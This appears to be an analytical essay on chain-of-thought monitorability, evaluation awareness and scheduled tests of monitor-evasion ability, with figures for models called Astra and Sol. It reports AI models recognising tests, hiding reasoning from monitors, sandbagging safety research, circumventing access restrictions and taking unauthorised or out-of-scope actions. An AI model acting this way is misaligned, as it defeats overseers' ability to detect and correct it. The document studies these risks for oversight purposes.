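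Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and thinks it safe to assume that later versions will always know they are being tested unless something changes. One comparison isn't enough evidence that they always will. But if awareness keeps rising, it will most weaken tests that don't tell the model to evade, because those depend on the model believing the situation is real. Tests that tell the model to evade don't depend on that belief, although a model that knows it is being tested could still fail on purpose to look incapable.

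Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In AISI's simulated hacking tests, Astra frequently considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly concluded that they were. If it attacks outsiders only when it has correctly concluded that they don't exist, the tests exaggerate the danger. The Mythos 5 incident is a reason not to assume this, since that model also wrote that its targets were simulated when they were real people.

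### What half as many flags can show

OpenAI's reply to much of this is that a model's underlying alignment is the main protection against harm, with monitoring as an additional layer. It also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. If Astra misbehaves less, the difficulty of seeing its misbehaviour is less of a concern.

The broadest evidence for this comes from a simulated deployment. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had both models write a new one, with another AI model simulating the tools' responses. A monitor then graded each result for misalignment. It flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times for serious misbehaviour, the kind a reasonable user would strongly object to.

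Chance is an unlikely explanation. If the flags are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 30% to 69%. But OpenAI determined misalignment by judging the CoT, and Astra's CoT gives less away. The number of flags depends on how often the model misbehaves and also on the monitor's recall, which this test did not measure. Suppose recall was 90% for Sol and there were no false alarms:

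| | Flags | Assumed recall | Serious acts | Acts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 73 | 90% | 81 | 8 |
| Astra | 34 | 90% | 38 | 4 |
| Astra | 34 | 81% | 42 | 8 |
| Astra | 34 | 60% | 57 | 23 |
| Astra | 34 | 42% | 81 | 47 |

Astra would misbehave as often as Sol only if recall fell to 42%. That seems too large a drop for acts as conspicuous as deleting data or switching off monitoring, so OpenAI is probably right that Astra commits fewer of them. But if recall is below about 81%, more of Astra's acts are missed than Sol's, so Astra could easily misbehave less often and still do more unnoticed serious harm.

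The case is weaker for minor misbehaviour, for which Astra received flags on 13.62% of tasks and Sol on 19.46%. A fall in the monitor's recall from 90% to 63% would be enough to account for that difference. Many of these flags concern overclaiming or concealed uncertainty, which an overseer relies more on the reasoning to detect. Most of the covert underperformance on safety research would not have appeared in such a count, because OpenAI's monitors did not flag it in actual use.

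The simulation was fairly convincing. A judge asked to pick the real run from a pair chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. Astra still voiced evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When all tasks where either model did so were excluded, Astra had 57% fewer serious flags, a slightly larger reduction than before. This exclusion would miss any awareness that the models didn't write down.

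A single new turn also can't reveal misbehaviour that builds up over a long task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar gap. The company paused internal access to a long-running model after failures that its pre-deployment tests had not captured.

Tests that score the model's actions give better support to OpenAI's reply. When Sol ran into a barrier such as an access restriction, it tried to get around it in 64% of runs at maximum effort, compared with 19% for Astra. In simulated office work, Sol caused unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised transactions or leaked data, 18.8% of the time, compared with 3.4% for Astra. With the instructions that users get by default about when to ask permission, the figures were 8.0% and 3.0%. A model can't improve these scores by writing less, though it might by recognising the test.

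But Astra doesn't behave better in all tests of this kind. In AISI's simulated hacking tests, Astra completed an attack on outside software suppliers in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, according to Financial Express. Stating the limits clearly helped a great deal. In OpenAI's published results, Astra took such out-of-scope actions in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra's better conduct elsewhere therefore doesn't carry over to every situation, and a developer can't assume that users will always spell out the limits.

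OpenAI could find out how much the monitor misses by having people check the outcomes of tasks it did not flag, but they would have to check many. If reviewers examined 3,000 of Astra's unflagged tasks at random and found nothing serious, there could still be about 50 serious acts among the rest, more than the monitor flagged in total. To be 95% confident that the monitor had missed fewer than 8, they would have to check about 17,000 tasks, nearly a third of the whole set.

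## Proposals to test evasion ability on a schedule

Reviewing the actions of deployed agents reveals evasion only after it has happened. For biological and cyber risks, developers try to act earlier by testing each new model for dangerous abilities and strengthening their safeguards if it reaches a level they chose in advance. They could do the same for the ability to evade a monitor.

### How dangerous-capability tests lead to action

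Such a scheme has four parts:

- The *threshold*, or red line, is the level of ability that the developer won't accept without stronger safeguards.
- The *testing interval* is how much time or training can pass between tests.
- The *safety margin* is the gap between the red line and a lower warning line, where the developer starts to act. It allows for what the model may gain before the next test and for ability that the last test missed.
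- The *required response* is what the developer has to do when a model crosses a line.

OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, has most of these parts. A model reaches High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. OpenAI can't test that directly, so it uses four sets of questions about laboratory work, each with an indicative threshold. Three of the thresholds are roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. GPT-6 Astra passed two thresholds on its raw scores and three on OpenAI's more cautious scoring, which counts refusals as correct answers. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as High.

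The response is clearest for hacking, where Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the higher level, Critical. At that level, the framework required safeguards even for use inside the company. OpenAI encrypted the saved versions of the model, restricted its early internal use and monitored all work in which it used tools. OpenAI also paused any work that did not comply until the work was brought into compliance.

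### What the four parts would be for evasion

Evasion tests have no obvious human baseline, unlike biology tests, which can compare a model with human experts. A natural red line is the point at which the developer's safety case no longer holds. If the case depends on a monitor catching 95% of completed sabotage, the red line is an evasion rate of 5% among runs in which the model completes the sabotage.

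Choosing that number takes judgement, but so does choosing thresholds in biology. OpenAI says it is difficult to set thresholds for three new tests of the Critical level, and it relied partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It set provisional numbers anyway and expects to change them.

An evasion threshold also has to specify the monitor and what it reads. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports an AISI simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of violations when it read only the record of actions, and 51% when it also read the full CoT. GPT-6 Astra would therefore fall below a 30% threshold in the first case and above it in the second. It is unclear why the extra information made the monitor worse or how many cases the comparison covered. AISI warns that models from the same family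 may share blind spots.

The timing of tests should depend on training as well as the calendar. A developer needs to test again whenever it makes a change that could invalidate the last result, such as rewarding shorter reasoning. It also needs to test during long training runs. Astra's control over its CoT rose especially during reinforcement learning, so a developer that tested only the finished model would have discovered this increase after using most of the computing power.

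Evasion differs most from biology and hacking in how a developer can respond. When Astra reached the Critical level for hacking, part of OpenAI's response was to monitor the model more, including its CoT. That helps less if the model can evade the monitor, so a developer would have to respond to a rise in evasion ability by limiting what the model can access, delaying the model, or finding another kind of oversight, instead of adding more of the same monitoring. In their May report, Taylor and colleagues judged that newer kinds of oversight, such as reading a model's internal activity, were not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. If a test shows that a model can evade the monitor, the developer should also have less confidence in every other safeguard that relies on that monitor.

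### What developers and governments do now

Current practice is mostly to measure and report. OpenAI has published controllability scores since GPT-5.4, and UK AISI has tracked the properties behind monitorability in its pre-deployment tests since May 2026. Neither has published a limit for its results. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says it wants to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards, and that it isn't trying to impose requirements on developers.

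AISI's tests also depend on the access developers give it. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to process full chains of thought only with OpenAI's own models, and that AISI considers its evaluations less effective and less comparable as a result. Scheduled tests must be comparable, because a change of monitor between two tests can look like a change in the model.

Some of OpenAI's internal rules are binding, including the requirement that a model have a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before it moves from internal use to release. The reviewers judge whether all the protections together are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. They can therefore approve a model despite a fall in monitorability if they think better alignment or containment makes up for it. This is a reasonable way to judge a whole system, but an outsider can't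 tell in advance what result would lead to a refusal.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Preparing that documentation would be a natural time to run evasion tests. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines also call for blocking thresholds on how often models recognise that they are being tested. These thresholds are the nearest thing to a binding limit on evasion, but they concern a different ability, and the guidelines don't cover deployment.

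The law also requires some reporting. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* describes a California law, SB 53, that requires frontier developers to assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of models and file quarterly summaries. A developer could include evasion results in such an assessment, but a requirement to assess a risk does not limit it. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to build in logging so that others can monitor the risks. Even a complete log may reveal little if the model does not write out its reasons.

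Even these reporting duties are in dispute. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, describes a draft federal bill from Anthropic that would stop states from requiring companies to publish safety plans and tests, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents. He thinks it would undo most of the flagship AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. (Anthropic has said that it will rewrite the wording on state laws, The Next Web reported in October.)

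Recommendations from researchers and industry have become more specific since 2025, when Korbak and colleagues asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. The Frontier Model Forum wants standards for measuring monitorability, and wants developers to use it as a key metric in development and deployment decisions. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends that developers publish evaluations in system cards and that governments prepare ways to verify compliance with possible future rules. Verification would matter most if several developers agreed to a limit, since each would want to know that the others were complying.

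### OpenAI's undefined limit

When OpenAI released Astra, it pledged that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit". Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* pointed out that the company did not explain how it might define that limit.

The pledge also makes an exception for further degradation if OpenAI has new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to unfamiliar situations. Such evidence could be a sound reason to rely less on monitoring. But OpenAI already cited Astra's better results on alignment tests as its reason for releasing a less monitorable model, so it matters what evidence would count as new. Without definitions of the limit and the exception, nobody outside the company could show that it had broken the pledge.

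Three days later, in *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". He did not specify what would make this necessary. He also thinks restraint by one company is not enough. He wants policies such as the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy to become safety bars that all developers must meet, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. Until then, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

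Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for AI that improves itself, argued for a limit on monitorability in particular. The Stack quotes him as saying that it is in everyone's interest to agree on "shared bounds for monitorability" to avoid races to the bottom. The concern is that a developer that keeps its models monitorable may have to use more compute for longer reasoning or give up a training method that works well, while a rival does neither. Monitoring already takes a lot of compute. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new system at about 20%.

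OpenAI has since taken up the idea of shared limits. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, OpenAI wants developers to show that they have adequate safeguards at each of a series of thresholds, beginning with a check on monitorability. It would use perplexity and other tests to judge when a model has reached a threshold. This could help with scheduling, because perplexity gives an early warning. But OpenAI left open where the threshold would be and how a developer would pass the check.

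### Where a warning line would have been

Suppose the red line for controllability is 50% on chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the range for which OpenAI reported its three scores. The 50% threshold is arbitrary but easy to interpret, since a model above it obeys instructions about its reasoning more often than not. Suppose also that the developer expects one release could raise the score by as much as 2.4 in log-odds, the increase from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol.

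The log-odds of 50% are 0, so the warning line is at −2.4, which corresponds to 1 / (1 + e^2.4), or about 8.3%. Sol scored 16.1% and would have crossed the warning line one release before Astra crossed the red line with 60.9%.

This example has the benefit of hindsight. The rise of 2.4 was known once OpenAI had tested Sol, so a developer could have drawn the line before training Astra. But it would have had to choose the red line, the range of lengths and the log-odds scale without knowing how the series continued. Other reasonable choices would have given different warnings:

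| Largest rise the developer plans for | Warning line | First of the three models to cross it |
|---|---|---|
| 14.4 percentage points, the rise from GPT-5.5 to Sol | 36% | Astra, already past the red line |
| 1.0 in log-odds | 27% | Astra, already past the red line |
| 2.4 in log-odds | 8.3% | Sol |
| 3.0 in log-odds | 4.7% | Sol |
| 4.8 in log-odds, or two releases at 2.4 each | 0.8% | GPT-5.5 |

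A developer that measured the same rise in percentage points would have had no warning. To get two releases' notice, it would have had to act on GPT-5.5, which obeyed only 1.7% of the time. Acting on such a low rate would have looked excessive, but a warning line only has to trigger closer testing, not stop development.

More generally, the warning line must be at least *g* × (*t* + *s*) below the red line, where *g* is the fastest expected rise in log-odds per unit of training, *t* is the amount of training between tests and *s* is the amount of further training before the developer can respond. Testing more often allows a higher warning line. Suppose control rises by 0.6 log-odds between checkpoints, and the developer needs one more checkpoint's worth of training to respond. The margin shrinks to 1.2 and the warning line moves up to 23%. This works only if the rise is fairly steady, because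 a sudden jump between two checkpoints could use up the whole margin.

The test also has to be large enough to show reliably whether a model is above or below the line. A model with a true score of 10% would still score below 8.3% about one time in seven on a test of 300 chains of thought. With 3,000, this would almost never happen.

The same method applies to the evasion rate. If the red line is 5% and the rate could rise by 2.4 in log-odds, the warning line is about 0.48%. To show with 95% confidence that a model's rate is below the warning line, testers need about 630 independent runs in which the model completes the forbidden task and the monitor catches it every time. These runs count only if the testers tried hard enough to get the model to evade the monitor.

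A good warning line would have been much harder to choose for the no-CoT time horizon. AISI's first estimates rose from 3.6 minutes for Sol to 30.9 minutes for Astra, a factor of about 8.6. If the red line were 20 minutes, the warning line would have needed to be 2.3 minutes, which Sol had already passed. But that factor was known only after Astra was tested, and the published forecast had predicted much slower growth. A developer that bases its margin on past growth should therefore plan for a larger rise than any it has seen.

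### What could go wrong with scheduled tests

Once a score can delay a release, developers have a reason to lower it without fixing the problem behind it. METR tripled controllability with a few hundred examples, so a developer might be able to reduce it with about as few by training a model to ignore instructions about its CoT. The model would then pass the test but might be just as able to hide a plan when it had its own reason to. OpenAI's goal of reversing the rise in controllability is worthwhile, but if a model has been trained specifically to lower its score, a lower score is weak evidence that it has become worse at evasion.

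Secret test tasks would help, but they wouldn't be enough if training changed how the model responds to that whole kind of instruction. OpenAI's jailbreak tests use a related safeguard, in which half the prompts come from an attacking model that OpenAI did not use to produce training data. A scheme could also combine measures that are hard to lower at the same time. A developer can teach a model to disobey instructions about its reasoning, but to shorten the model's no-CoT horizon, it would probably have to give up useful ability.

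Outsiders with access to training records could check whether a developer had trained towards the test. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside developers and test specific claims, such as that monitors cover all internal use and would detect a model that had escaped control. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first trial. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will assess several claims, including that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. OpenAI can ask for confidential material to be removed from the published reports, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable.

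Mowshowitz welcomes the trial but thinks it falls short of an earlier promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. A four-month trial also does not amount to testing on a regular schedule, but it could establish a baseline for later tests. Access to saved versions of a model would let evaluators see when its monitorability changed.

Models may also recognise the test. Exame reports an OpenAI study in which six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of sessions from real use. OpenAI replies that models with better scores in its evaluation still tended to behave better in production, so the test remained useful for comparing models. That supports using scheduled tests to detect a trend, but gives less support to a fixed threshold, which depends on accurate scores.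 If recognition improved every model's score by 10 points, the ranking would stay the same, but a model that should have failed could pass.

Instructed tests are less vulnerable to this, especially if developers first fine-tune the model on successful evasions. In uninstructed tests, developers will have to keep replacing scenarios, since OpenAI has found that a setting that looked real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Results from the old and new scenarios won't be comparable unless developers run both sets together at least once. OpenAI did this with some of its biology tests, reporting results from the old tests one last time alongside those from their replacements.

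Controllability and the no-CoT horizon are also only proxies for evasion ability, and may fail to track it. Taylor and colleagues identified more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade, some of which might not affect either score. For example, a future model might store its memories in a form that people can't read, or keep learning between sessions. The best response is to use the proxies as easy-to-run alarms and repeat the full evasion tests at fixed points even if no alarm goes off. False alarms would then lead to some unnecessary testing, but a problem the proxies missed would go unnoticed only until the next full test. Any new way of storing memory or communicating with other agents should also trigger a full test, whatever the scores.

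Finally, a threshold changes little unless crossing it has consequences. An analysis covered by Help Net Security found a named role that can approve temporary use of a model before an audit is complete, but no publicly named role responsible for withdrawing it. OpenAI will sometimes hold a model back, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra, and its safety committee can oversee such decisions. But a company that chooses its response after seeing the result can always find a reason to go ahead, especially if a competitor is about to release something.

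A developer can commit to a response in advance without promising to stop all work. At the warning line, it could run larger evasion tests and give outside testers more time. At the red line, it could stop counting the affected monitor as a safeguard in its safety case, so the model could advance only if the remaining protections were sufficient. This would still allow a release like Astra's, since monitors that also had access to its actions caught nearly all the tested sabotage. But a developer could not rely on CoT monitoring to catch deliberately poor safety research after its own tests had shown that the monitor misses most covert underperformance.
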